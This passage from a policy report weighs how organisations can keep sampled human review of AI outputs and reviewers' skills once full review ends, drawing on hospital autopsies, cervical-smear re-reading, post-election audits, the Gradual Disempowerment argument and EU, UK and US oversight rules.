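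Experts' time also has other uses. Where radiologists are scarce, patients may wait weeks for an X-ray report. In the 200 hours that the sample takes, radiologists could report 2,000 of the waiting X-rays. If 5% showed disease, 100 patients would learn of it sooner, whereas the sample would be expected to reveal one error by the AI. This is a strong reason to keep the sample no larger than necessary, but a weaker reason to drop it, because ending full review has already freed 9,800 hours for the backlog, and dropping the sample would add only 2% more.

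Experts might also review less of each case. When Tan and colleagues used human judgements on three aspects of a scientific paper instead of ten, the average error differed by no more than 0.013 points on a ten-point scale. Reviewing fewer aspects costs less, but gives the reviewer no practice in judging a whole case.

Fears about lost skill have also proved wrong before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' skills. Those students were still learning mathematics from teachers, so they are a poor comparison for specialists whose work has largely disappeared. But the result counts against assuming that any tool that does part of a task must weaken its user.

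Finally, an organisation can compare the cost of a review with the cost of an error. In the example, a review costs $10, so catching errors pays for it only if the error rate multiplied by the cost of an error exceeds $10. At an error rate of 0.05%, each error would have to cost more than $20,000. If errors cost $5,000, review isn't worth its price once the error rate is below 0.2%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) proposes using the rule of three to show that a system's error rate is that low, which here would take about 1,500 audits without an error.

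In one of the paper's tests, skipping review was acceptable if the error rate was below 4.5%, and establishing that takes about 67 clean audits. The 140 clean briefs in the test put the rate below 2.1%, so review could have been skipped, but only because someone had checked those briefs. This rule deals fairly with the cost of ordinary errors, but it doesn't cover what happens if the system changes after the audits or who would carry out the next ones.

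### What the alternatives preserve

An organisation has options other than keeping a live sample or doing nothing. The table compares what it could do with about 200 specialist hours a year, or $20,000 before overheads.

| Use of the time | What the organisation gets | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Blind-first review of live outputs | 2,000 unaided judgements, one real error expected, and a say over current decisions | Frequent errors to learn from, unless it plants some |
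| Archived cases or simulators | 2,000 practice cases with known answers and as many rare problems as it likes | Evidence about the current system, and any say over its decisions |
| Scheduled work without AI | 2,000 decisions made entirely by people | The system's accuracy on those cases |
| Incident investigation | Ten investigations at 20 hours each | Errors that nobody noticed |
| An AI reviewer, with people adjudicating its objections | About 20 real errors found | Errors that both AIs miss, and practice on ordinary cases |

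Archived cases are probably the best value for maintaining skill. Reviewers can see more difficult cases in a week than a live sample would bring in a year, learn the right answer immediately, and make mistakes without harming anyone. Archived cases can also be used to test reviewers. In a Tuck School of Business podcast on how expertise erodes in organisations that use AI, the management scholars Robert Shumsky and Alva Taylor advise leaders to test whether staff can still spot errors, as well as evaluating the AI's output. Simulators serve the same purposes for work that unfolds over time, such as running a process plant, but they may cost far more to build than a library of old X-rays.

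Scheduled work without AI is harder to justify when the system is very accurate. If people get 5% of cases wrong, 2,000 decisions made without AI will include about 100 mistakes, compared with one if the system had decided. Patients or claimants would be subject to those extra mistakes so that reviewers could get practice. Blind-first review gives reviewers much the same practice, because they judge each case before seeing the system's answer, but the system's answer still stands. Singh and colleagues list related measures, such as requiring people to handle a minimum number of cases unaided before they can use AI. These suit trainees better, since someone usually checks their work already.

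Investigating incidents teaches people how the system fails, and the organisation can often use the findings to prevent a repeat. But cases arise irregularly, and only when someone notices that something went wrong. An organisation that relied on investigations alone would get the least practice when its errors were hardest to see.

The AI reviewer is easily the best option for finding errors. The table assumes, as before, that it catches 40% of the system's errors and wrongly objects to 1% of correct outputs. It would raise about 1,020 objections a year, which people could adjudicate in about 200 hours at 12 minutes each. An organisation that cares only about catching errors should spend its money this way, even though AI reviewers tend to share the blind spots of the systems they check. But people would see only the cases the AI reviewer had flagged, so they would become less familiar with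 ordinary cases and could not discover errors that both systems had missed.

Only live cases show what the system is doing now to the people it currently serves. An archive won't include cases from a scanner the hospital installed last month, or cases on a form the benefits agency has just redesigned, until somebody notices the change and adds examples. In a live case, the reviewer can also ask the patient or claimant for more information, and somebody can still reverse the decision. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* also claims that people acquire the unwritten part of expertise through immersion rather than instruction. That supports live work in general, but reading eight cases a week provides little immersion. Reviewers will get far more if they spend the rest of the week on related cases.

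Archived cases can maintain much of the reviewers' skill and an AI reviewer can catch more errors, so the organisation doesn't have to rely on the live sample for everything. If it gave half of the 200 hours to archived cases, it would still review 1,000 live outputs. If reviewers found no errors in a year, that would put the error rate below 0.3% instead of below 0.15%, a modest loss of information for a large gain in useful practice.

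### How competition and budgets wear the sample down

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power, because institutions would replace them one task at a time. Companies that keep strict human oversight would be at a significant disadvantage against those that hand control to AI. Governments would face similar pressure because automated administration could cost less in the long run. The paper also describes *anticipatory disinvestment*, in which firms and individuals stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take over the task. A shortage of future reviewers could therefore begin before the system has passed its tests.

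Competitive pressure is a stronger argument against full review than against a small sample. In the example, full review adds $10 to the cost of each output, and a rival that dropped it could charge much less. The sample adds $1.70, including overheads. That could still matter in a business with thin margins, but few customers would change supplier over it. Kulveit and colleagues offer reasoning about incentives, not data on firms that gave up review, so we don't know how quickly competition would remove a cost of this size.

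Budget rounds may be the greater danger. A benefits agency has no competitors, but every year somebody can point to $170,000 spent on finding one error or none. If the yearly chance of a serious failure is 1%, a manager who cancels the sample and moves on after three years will have saved $510,000 and has a 97% chance of seeing no such failure. Losses also come late in Catrinescu's model. In the baseline, a firm loses no output until 2032 and only 1.5% by 2035, although by then its capacity to do the work that AI can't has fallen by 41%. Many of the model's parameters are assumptions, so the dates mean little, but a loss that comes late and doesn't show up in the accounts is easy to leave out of a budget.

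Managers can also weaken the sample without cancelling it. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that reviewers can do their work properly only if they have enough hours to give each output the time it needs. If a manager cuts the 200 hours to 120 but keeps the 2% target, each review shrinks from six minutes to 3.6, yet the organisation could truthfully report that it still reviews 2% of its outputs. The paper cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners with fewer hours per application searched less, granted more patents, and granted weaker ones.

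If a regulator, an insurer or a large customer required every competitor to keep the sample, none would gain an advantage by dropping it. An industry fund could pay for a shared pool of reviewers, so that no employer has to pay to train people whom its rivals then hire. Within an organisation, the budget for the sample should belong to someone who answers for serious failures, not to the manager whose targets depend on the savings. Caosun and Aral suggest judging managers partly on how their workers' skills develop over several years, using bonuses that are delayed or can be reclaimed, as some firms already do for financial results.

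When the organisation first ends full review, it should also write down what evidence would justify shrinking or ending the sample. Otherwise, a quiet year or a tight budget will serve as the reason. Its yearly report should include the hours reviewers spent and the share of planted errors they caught, because the percentage of outputs reviewed can stay the same even if reviewers spend less time reading each one.

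## Where have such checks been required, kept or abandoned?

Hospitals, laboratories and election offices ran sampled human checks long before there were AI systems to review. Hospitals have largely given up one such check, the autopsy. American laboratories still re-read a tenth of the cervical smears their screeners call negative, because a federal rule requires it. Several US states hand-count a sample of paper ballots after machines have counted them all.

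### The hospital autopsy

An autopsy lets doctors compare their diagnosis with what a pathologist finds in the body. The US Joint Commission on Accreditation of Hospitals used to expect autopsies after 20% to 25% of hospital deaths, but dropped that standard in 1971. According to *The autopsy as a quality assurance tool*, an article in the laboratory magazine MLO, the Commission dropped it because no single percentage could suit community hospitals, teaching hospitals and referral centres.

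*Autopsies in the United States in 2020* (Hoyert, 2023) reports that the share of US deaths followed by an autopsy fell from 19.1% in 1972 to 7.4% in 2020, when the rate for hospital inpatients was 3.1%. For deaths from disease, the rate fell from 16.9% in 1972 to 4.3% in 2007, according to *The Changing Profile of Autopsied Deaths in the United States, 1972–2007* (Hoyert, 2011). But pathologists autopsied 98.7% of homicide victims in 2020, because the law requires homicides to be investigated.

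The end of the minimum rate probably contributed to the decline. Hoyert describes stable autopsy rates from the 1950s until the early 1970s, although MLO says the fall began before the standard ended. Van den Tweel and Wittekind (2015) list other causes in *The medical autopsy as quality assurance tool in clinical medicine*: doctors' confidence in modern scans, fear of lawsuits, poor pay for the work and medical courses that leave autopsies out. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, also stopped paying directly for autopsies in 1986. The American standard did not apply in Japan, yet the autopsy rate in its university hospitals fell from about 40% in 1989 to 4.9% in 2020, according to *Usefulness of Pathological Autopsy for Patients With Malignant Tumors*.

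Medicare removed its last provision on autopsies in 2019. The provision had said only that hospital staff should try to obtain them after unusual deaths and deaths of legal or educational interest. Medicare said it was deferring to state law. The American Society for Clinical Pathology (ASCP, 2019) replied that state autopsy laws were inconsistent and far too weak to protect patients.

#### What autopsies still found

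Doctors' confidence had some basis, since diagnosis did improve. *Changes in Rate of Autopsy-Detected Diagnostic Errors Over Time* (Shojania, Burton and colleagues, 2003) combined 53 autopsy series from a 40-year period. A major error was a missed diagnosis involving the main cause of death, and a class I error was a major error that had probably also affected the patient's outcome. The median series had major errors in 23.5% of autopsies and class I errors in 9.0%. After adjustment for differences between the series, major errors fell by about 19% per decade and class I errors by about a third per decade.

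These rates don't describe all deaths, because doctors choose which ones to investigate. Shojania and colleagues estimated that a US hospital of the time would find class I errors in 6.7% of autopsies if it autopsied 5% of its deaths, and in 4.1% if it autopsied all of them. Picking the puzzling cases raised the yield by only about 60%, so doctors were not very good at guessing where they had gone wrong. Exception routing depends on an AI system being better at identifying its own likely errors.

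On those estimates, a hospital with 1,000 deaths a year would have about 41 class I errors. If it examined 31 of the patients who died, the inpatient rate for 2020, it would find about two.

The shortage of autopsies also makes doctors look better at diagnosis than they are. The same researchers later estimated how many cases of certain diseases go unnoticed in patients who never have an autopsy. Including these cases reduced the share of pulmonary embolisms that doctors detect before death from a reported 97% to an estimated 91%, and the share of aortic dissections from 93% to 82%.

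Newer studies still find missed diagnoses, at rates that depend heavily on the patients and on how doctors choose which ones to autopsy. *Who Is at Risk for Diagnostic Discrepancies?*, a study of 1,800 autopsies in Berlin, reports class I errors in 10.7% of the cases from 2008. *Comparison of antemortem clinical diagnosis and post-mortem findings* reports class I errors in 2.3% of cases among intensive-care patients at a hospital that autopsied 53.3% of those who died. In *Post-surgical Autopsy Findings*, a 2025 review of deaths after surgery, the autopsy disagreed with the clinical diagnosis in 21% to 47% of cases, depending on the study, with no clear trend over time.

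Finding errors through autopsies is useful only if somebody acts on them, and the record of doing so is poor. Van den Tweel and Wittekind know of no study showing that autopsies directly improve patient care. They complain that reports usually stay in pathology departments' files, where nobody analyses them together. They also expect pathologists who do fewer autopsies to get worse at them, and the Royal College of Pathologists in Britain now offers a training route that omits autopsies.

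The comparison with AI is loose. A pathologist sees tissue that the doctors never saw, whereas a radiologist who re-reads an X-ray has the same image as the AI. Autopsies can cost thousands of dollars each, usually need the family's consent and come too late to help the patient. The error rate was also much higher, since even 4.1% is about 80 times the AI system's 0.05% in the running example. Hospitals abandoned a check that was still finding many serious errors, which is a warning about how easily a review sample can disappear, but much weaker evidence that sampling a very accurate system's outputs would be worthwhile.

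### Re-reading cervical smears

Laboratory screeners check cervical (Pap) smears for cells that are cancerous or could become so. In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on "Pap mills", cut-rate laboratories whose screeners had an incentive to rush. In *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, Paxton (2010) credits that report with opening the way to a 1988 federal law and the laboratory regulation that followed.

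Under current US federal rules, published online in the eCFR, a laboratory must review at least 10% of the cases its screeners have read as negative. It chooses these cases at random from its whole caseload and must include some from patients at higher than average risk of cervical cancer. A supervisor or an experienced screener must finish the second reading before the laboratory reports the result. Under official guidance, screeners shouldn't know in advance which slides the laboratory will pick.

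Under the rule, laboratories use these reviews to assess screeners as well as to correct results. The reviews help determine how many slides each screener may read in a day, up to a maximum of 100, and the laboratory must reconsider each person's limit at least every six months. A separate provision applies when a patient has a serious abnormality. The laboratory must then re-read the normal smears it holds from her previous five years.

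#### Few misses, and an unreliable second reader

Random re-reading finds few misses. In a table of studies compiled by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*, random samples typically turned up 2 to 7 misses per 1,000 negative smears. *False-Negative Rate of Papanicolaou Testing*, a later survey of 124 Thai laboratories, found abnormalities in 0.63% of 330,075 re-read smears. A laboratory with 100,000 negative smears would re-read 10,000 and find 20 to 70 misses, compared with about one error a year for the 2% sample in the running example.

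The share of misses found depends heavily on which slides are reviewed. One state laboratory in the CDC table found misses in 0.7% of a random sample, 1.5% of smears from high-risk patients, and 13.6% of earlier smears from patients who later had a serious diagnosis. Because the last group was selected after the diagnosis was known, it helps show how screeners make mistakes but can't be used to estimate how often they make them.

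Second readers also miss most abnormal slides. Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001), in *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, analysed 25,124 slides from a clinical trial of AutoPap, a machine that reads smears. People doing routine re-reading found 11 cases and missed 73% of the abnormal slides, more than three times the miss rate of the first screening. AutoPap found 80 cases when it did the re-reading, with a miss rate of 34%.

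Routine re-reading lowered the laboratories' overall miss rate by less than one percentage point, compared with 5.7 points for AutoPap. The human re-readers missed every case of more definite abnormalities, although there were few to find. Renshaw and colleagues conclude that a laboratory can't use routine re-reading to calculate its miss rate, one of the main things people hope to learn from a random sample. If second readers catch only 27% of misses, a laboratory that finds misses in 0.5% of re-read smears actually has them in nearly 2%.

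The trial did not test why the second readers did so badly, but they had two disadvantages described earlier. Abnormal slides were rare, and the readers knew that a colleague had already called each slide negative. Blind-first review would have removed the second disadvantage, and seeded errors would at least have shown how many abnormal slides they were missing.

British laboratories chose a different method. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, reports that experts there recommended giving every negative slide a second look of about 60 seconds rather than fully re-reading 10% of them. They did so because research had found this rapid review just as good at preventing misses. By 1999, all Welsh laboratories and 96% of English ones had some form of it. At least two Welsh laboratories tested their rapid review by mixing known positive slides into the pile, an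 early use of seeded errors.

A quick look at everything suits a task where a reader may spot an abnormality at a glance, but it would work much less well for a 30-page benefit file. These studies measured only the errors that readers found or missed, not whether either method maintained the readers' own skills.

#### When a machine reads the smears

AutoPap, an automated reader of Pap smears, was first used to check people's work. In December 1997, US regulators allowed automated readers only to re-read smears that a person had already called negative, according to *Appendix B. Automated Rescreening of Pap Smear Slides*. The FDA approved AutoPap for first readings on 5 May 1998, as a copy of its record on beudamed shows. The approval followed a study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, according to Oncology News International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap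 Smear Screening*.

The machine could then clear up to 25% of the slides it processed without human review. It had to select at least 15% of all processed slides for a second manual review, according to FDA wording reproduced by PubAnnotation. Laboratories could not use it on slides they had marked as high-risk. The approval thus combined autonomous reading of normal results with required human review nearly three decades before the proposals for chest X-rays.

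However, the human review didn't cover the slides that the machine had cleared, so it couldn't catch any that were cleared wrongly. A second manual review implies a first one, so the reviewed slides came from the group that people were already reading. The 10% rule doesn't obviously fill the gap, because its wording covers cases that qualified individuals have interpreted as negative, and no individual interprets a slide that the machine has cleared. The regulation requires laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions when they use automated devices, and under official guidance, inspectors ask how a laboratory makes sure that the right slides are set aside. Neither requires people to review a random sample of the cleared slides.

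Later systems mostly still have a person review every slide, but show them less of it. Faison (2012), a presentation on laboratory workload, describes a system that directs the screener to 22 fields on the slide, with a full manual reading if anything looks abnormal. Reviewing the fields takes about 1.35 minutes, compared with 4.8 minutes for a whole slide. In a newer system, Genius, AI picks out cells and displays them in a gallery, and a cytologist or pathologist decides on the diagnosis (Innolitics, *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI algorithm*). Slides that a screener interprets as negative with this system fall within the 10% rule, so the second reader is checking the combined work of a person and a machine, and either could have caused a miss.

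The American rule has lasted because the law sets a specific percentage, which an inspector can verify from the laboratory's records. The weakness of such a rule, as its results show, is that a laboratory can re-read its 10% every year and comply fully while its second readers miss nearly three-quarters of the errors.

### Hand counts after machine counts

Vote-counting machines are very accurate at reading properly marked ballots, and officials test them before each election. Several states still have people check a random sample of the paper ballots afterwards. California has required a hand count of the ballots from 1% of precincts since the 1960s. A newer method, the *risk-limiting audit*, uses a larger sample when the result is closer. Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, developed it in the late 2000s, and in 2017 Colorado became the first state to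 use it statewide.

The audit tests whether the reported winner really won. It works like this:

1. Officials secure the paper ballots and list where each batch is stored.
2. They set a *risk limit*, for example 5%. This is the largest chance that the audit will accept the reported winner if a full hand count would name somebody else.
3. They choose ballots at random, often by rolling dice in public to start the random-number generator.
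4. People read the chosen ballots by eye.
5. If the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough, the audit stops. Otherwise people read more ballots, up to a full hand count, which then decides the result.

The sample size follows from the margin. Suppose that the machines keep a record of how they read each ballot, so that people can compare the two. Let m be the winner's reported lead as a share of all ballots. One misread ballot can distort the lead by at most two votes, when the machine gives the winner a vote that belonged to the loser. If the machines have named the wrong winner, they must therefore have misread at least m/2 of the ballots. The chance that n random ballots include none of these errors is at most

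(1 − m/2)^n

Setting this equal to a risk limit of 5% gives n ≈ 3/(m/2), or 6/m. This is the rule of three again, except that m/2, the smallest error rate that could have changed the winner, replaces the system's unknown error rate.

Some machines keep no record that people can match to individual ballots, so people tally the votes in the sample instead. In the simplest version, with two candidates, the audit starts with a score of 1. Each ballot for the reported winner multiplies the score by (1 + m), and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by (1 − m). The audit stops when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit. If the reported result is correct, this takes about 6/m² ballots on average.

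| Winner's lead | Ballots needed when people compare each with the machine's record | Ballots needed on average when people only tally the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29 | About 150 |
| 10% | 59 | About 610 |
| 2% | 299 | About 15,000 |

The middle column assumes people find no discrepancies, so real audits plan for somewhat larger samples. As with AI outputs, the size of the sample matters, not its share of the total, so a state with five million voters and a town with 50,000 need about the same sample for the same lead.

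States keep auditing accurate vote-counting machines because an average accuracy figure can't rule out the failures they worry about. Staff set up the machines again for every election, with new candidates and ballot layouts. A wrong setting or a deliberate attack could shift thousands of votes even if the scanners worked perfectly on the test ballots. The audit also gives the losing side evidence that doesn't require them to trust the software or the people who run it.

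Post-election audits can also expose errors outside the machines. In Georgia in 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by only about a quarter of a percentage point, so the audit became a hand count of roughly five million ballots. The count confirmed the winner and found about 2,600 ballots in Floyd County that staff had never scanned. Testing the scanners' accuracy would not have revealed those ballots. Similarly, an AI system can be correct on every case it receives while some cases never reach it.

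Hand counts of ballots differ from human review of AI in several ways. Almost anyone can read a ballot, so election offices don't have to maintain the skills of scarce experts. Two people will nearly always agree on what a ballot says, but radiologists often disagree about an X-ray. An election also combines all its ballots into one result, which small errors usually don't change, whereas a single wrong diagnosis harms a patient even if the other 99,999 outputs are right. Finally, the hand count overrules the machine. Letting a reviewer overrule the AI would be a mistake in the running example, because the system is right in about 96% of their disputes.

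An organisation can still borrow the practice of deciding in advance what the sample must show and what happens if it fails. For example, 2,000 reviews with no errors would support a claim that the error rate is below 0.15%. If reviewers found one error, they would have to reach a total of about 3,200 reviews without finding another. In practice they would need somewhat more, because checking the data repeatedly raises the chance of a false pass. If errors kept appearing, the organisation would return to full review. Few accuracy thresholds come with such a written commitment.

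### What the law asks of AI systems

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed general rules on human oversight. Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor how the system performs, and to keep its logs for at least six months.

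Those duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry trade body.

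Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires anyone to review a continuing random sample. Article 14 mostly covers what overseers must be able to do, but for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, it also generally requires two competent people to verify a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires overseers to be competent but doesn't specify how to maintain that competence. An overseer whose skill has faded arguably no longer meets the requirement, but the organisation would have to test for that, and neither article sets a test. The World Economic Forum article on oversight makes a similar criticism, that the Act assumes a stable relationship between what people can do and what machines can do.

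#### Meaningful review under data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. If an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

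An organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having somebody click "approve". The World Economic Forum explains that regulators require meaningful human involvement, so the reviewer must have the authority to overrule the system and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data.

A retained review sample doesn't satisfy this test for cases outside the sample. If people read 2% of benefit decisions, the other 98% are still automated. The right to contest a decision brings some of those cases to a person, but only when someone complains.

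The United Kingdom has loosened its version of the rule. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more decisions without meaningful human involvement, subject to safeguards, but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), comes closest to describing a review sample in its audit guidance, *Human review*. The ICO expects organisations to document how they will test the system, including the sampling method and size, target accuracy and tolerated errors. They should also log each time a reviewer overrides the AI, and why. Reviewers should be suitably qualified and trained, have a manageable caseload, and be independent enough to influence senior decisions.

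One optional measure is a "mystery shopping" exercise, in which testers give reviewers deliberately misleading information to see whether the reviewers' input is meaningful. The ICO also suggests having a manual fallback. This covers much of what earlier sections recommend, but it is only guidance, and it calls for human review "where appropriate". It doesn't require sampling to continue once the system has met its target, or recommend that reviewers practise the work unaided.

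#### British X-rays

British hospitals face a stricter rule for medical images. According to Nash and colleagues, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations require a human operator to be the final signatory of each report. The regulations also define a report as a clinical evaluation that covers the implications of the image as well as its contents. For example, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal, but an AI given only the X-ray lacks the information needed to recommend the scan.

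The signature requirement means a person must review every image, so it rules out reviewing only a sample. It also doesn't require sample reviews if Parliament removes the signature. Nash and colleagues want the health professions, regulators and industry to agree on safety thresholds and monitoring before any change. Public opinion may slow such a change. In a survey they cite, 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology, but only 5% endorsed AI that works autonomously.

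#### US federal rules

US federal rules on human review vary by field. Private Medicare plans can't deny care as medically unnecessary until a physician or another suitable professional has reviewed the denial. The rule doesn't require review of approvals, which makes sense if wrongful denials do the most harm.

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to monitor "high-impact" AI after deployment, including through periodic human review where feasible. Agencies must also train and assess the people who operate it. This is the nearest thing to a federal requirement for continuing review of AI, but it sets no sample size, doesn't require random selection, and lets agencies waive these requirements in some circumstances.

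The clearest example of a compulsory sample is in SNAP, the federal food assistance programme. Every state must draw random samples of cases throughout the year and have reviewers investigate whether each decision was correct. Federal staff re-review some of these cases, and a state that disagrees with their finding can go to arbitration. These checks long predate modern AI, but they apply to a benefits decision whether a caseworker or software did the work. They measure the accuracy of decisions and don't require caseworkers to keep up their skills.

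| Rule | Who or what people review | Continuing random sample? | Upkeep of reviewers' skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (not yet applicable) | Depends on the system and its risks | No | Competence and training, but no set practice |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions, with exceptions | No | Reviewers must be competent; no set practice |
| ICO guidance | AI decisions, where appropriate | Sampling in tests, with no duty to continue indefinitely | Qualifications and training |
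| UK radiation rules | Every medical image they cover | No, since a person signs every report | No set amount of unaided reading |
| US cervical smear rule | Smears that people have read as negative | Yes, at least 10% | Regular assessment of each screener |
| US food assistance rules | Benefit decisions | Yes | No |
| White House memorandum of 2025 | High-impact federal AI | Periodic human review, not necessarily random | Training and assessment |

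None of these rules requires both a random sample of an AI system's outputs and regular unaided practice for the people who review them. The American rule that radiologists read at least 960 mammograms in 24 months comes closest to requiring the practice. If AI cleared so many mammograms that a radiologist fell below that number, the radiologist would have to make up the difference before reading independently again. A hospital that wanted its radiologists to keep reading independently would therefore have a legal reason to leave them enough mammograms.

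### Organisations that have made the choice

There are few documented cases from the past two years. Companies are more willing to announce what their systems can do without people than to say how much of the output people still read.

Recidiviz is the clearest example of an organisation keeping a sample. Its staff still read some unflagged outputs from its transcription tool, described in the first section, after general release. But they are checking meeting summaries, which most of them can do without the years of training a radiologist needs.

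Vara's certificate allows hospitals to stop having radiologists read clearly normal mammograms. Nash and colleagues note that an earlier European certificate, issued to the company Oxipit, allows the same for chest X-rays with no abnormality. Certification doesn't show whether a particular hospital has stopped reading these images, or what it checks if it has. A hospital that buys such a system could still have radiologists read a random share of the cleared images, but it would have to find the money and the radiologists' time itself.
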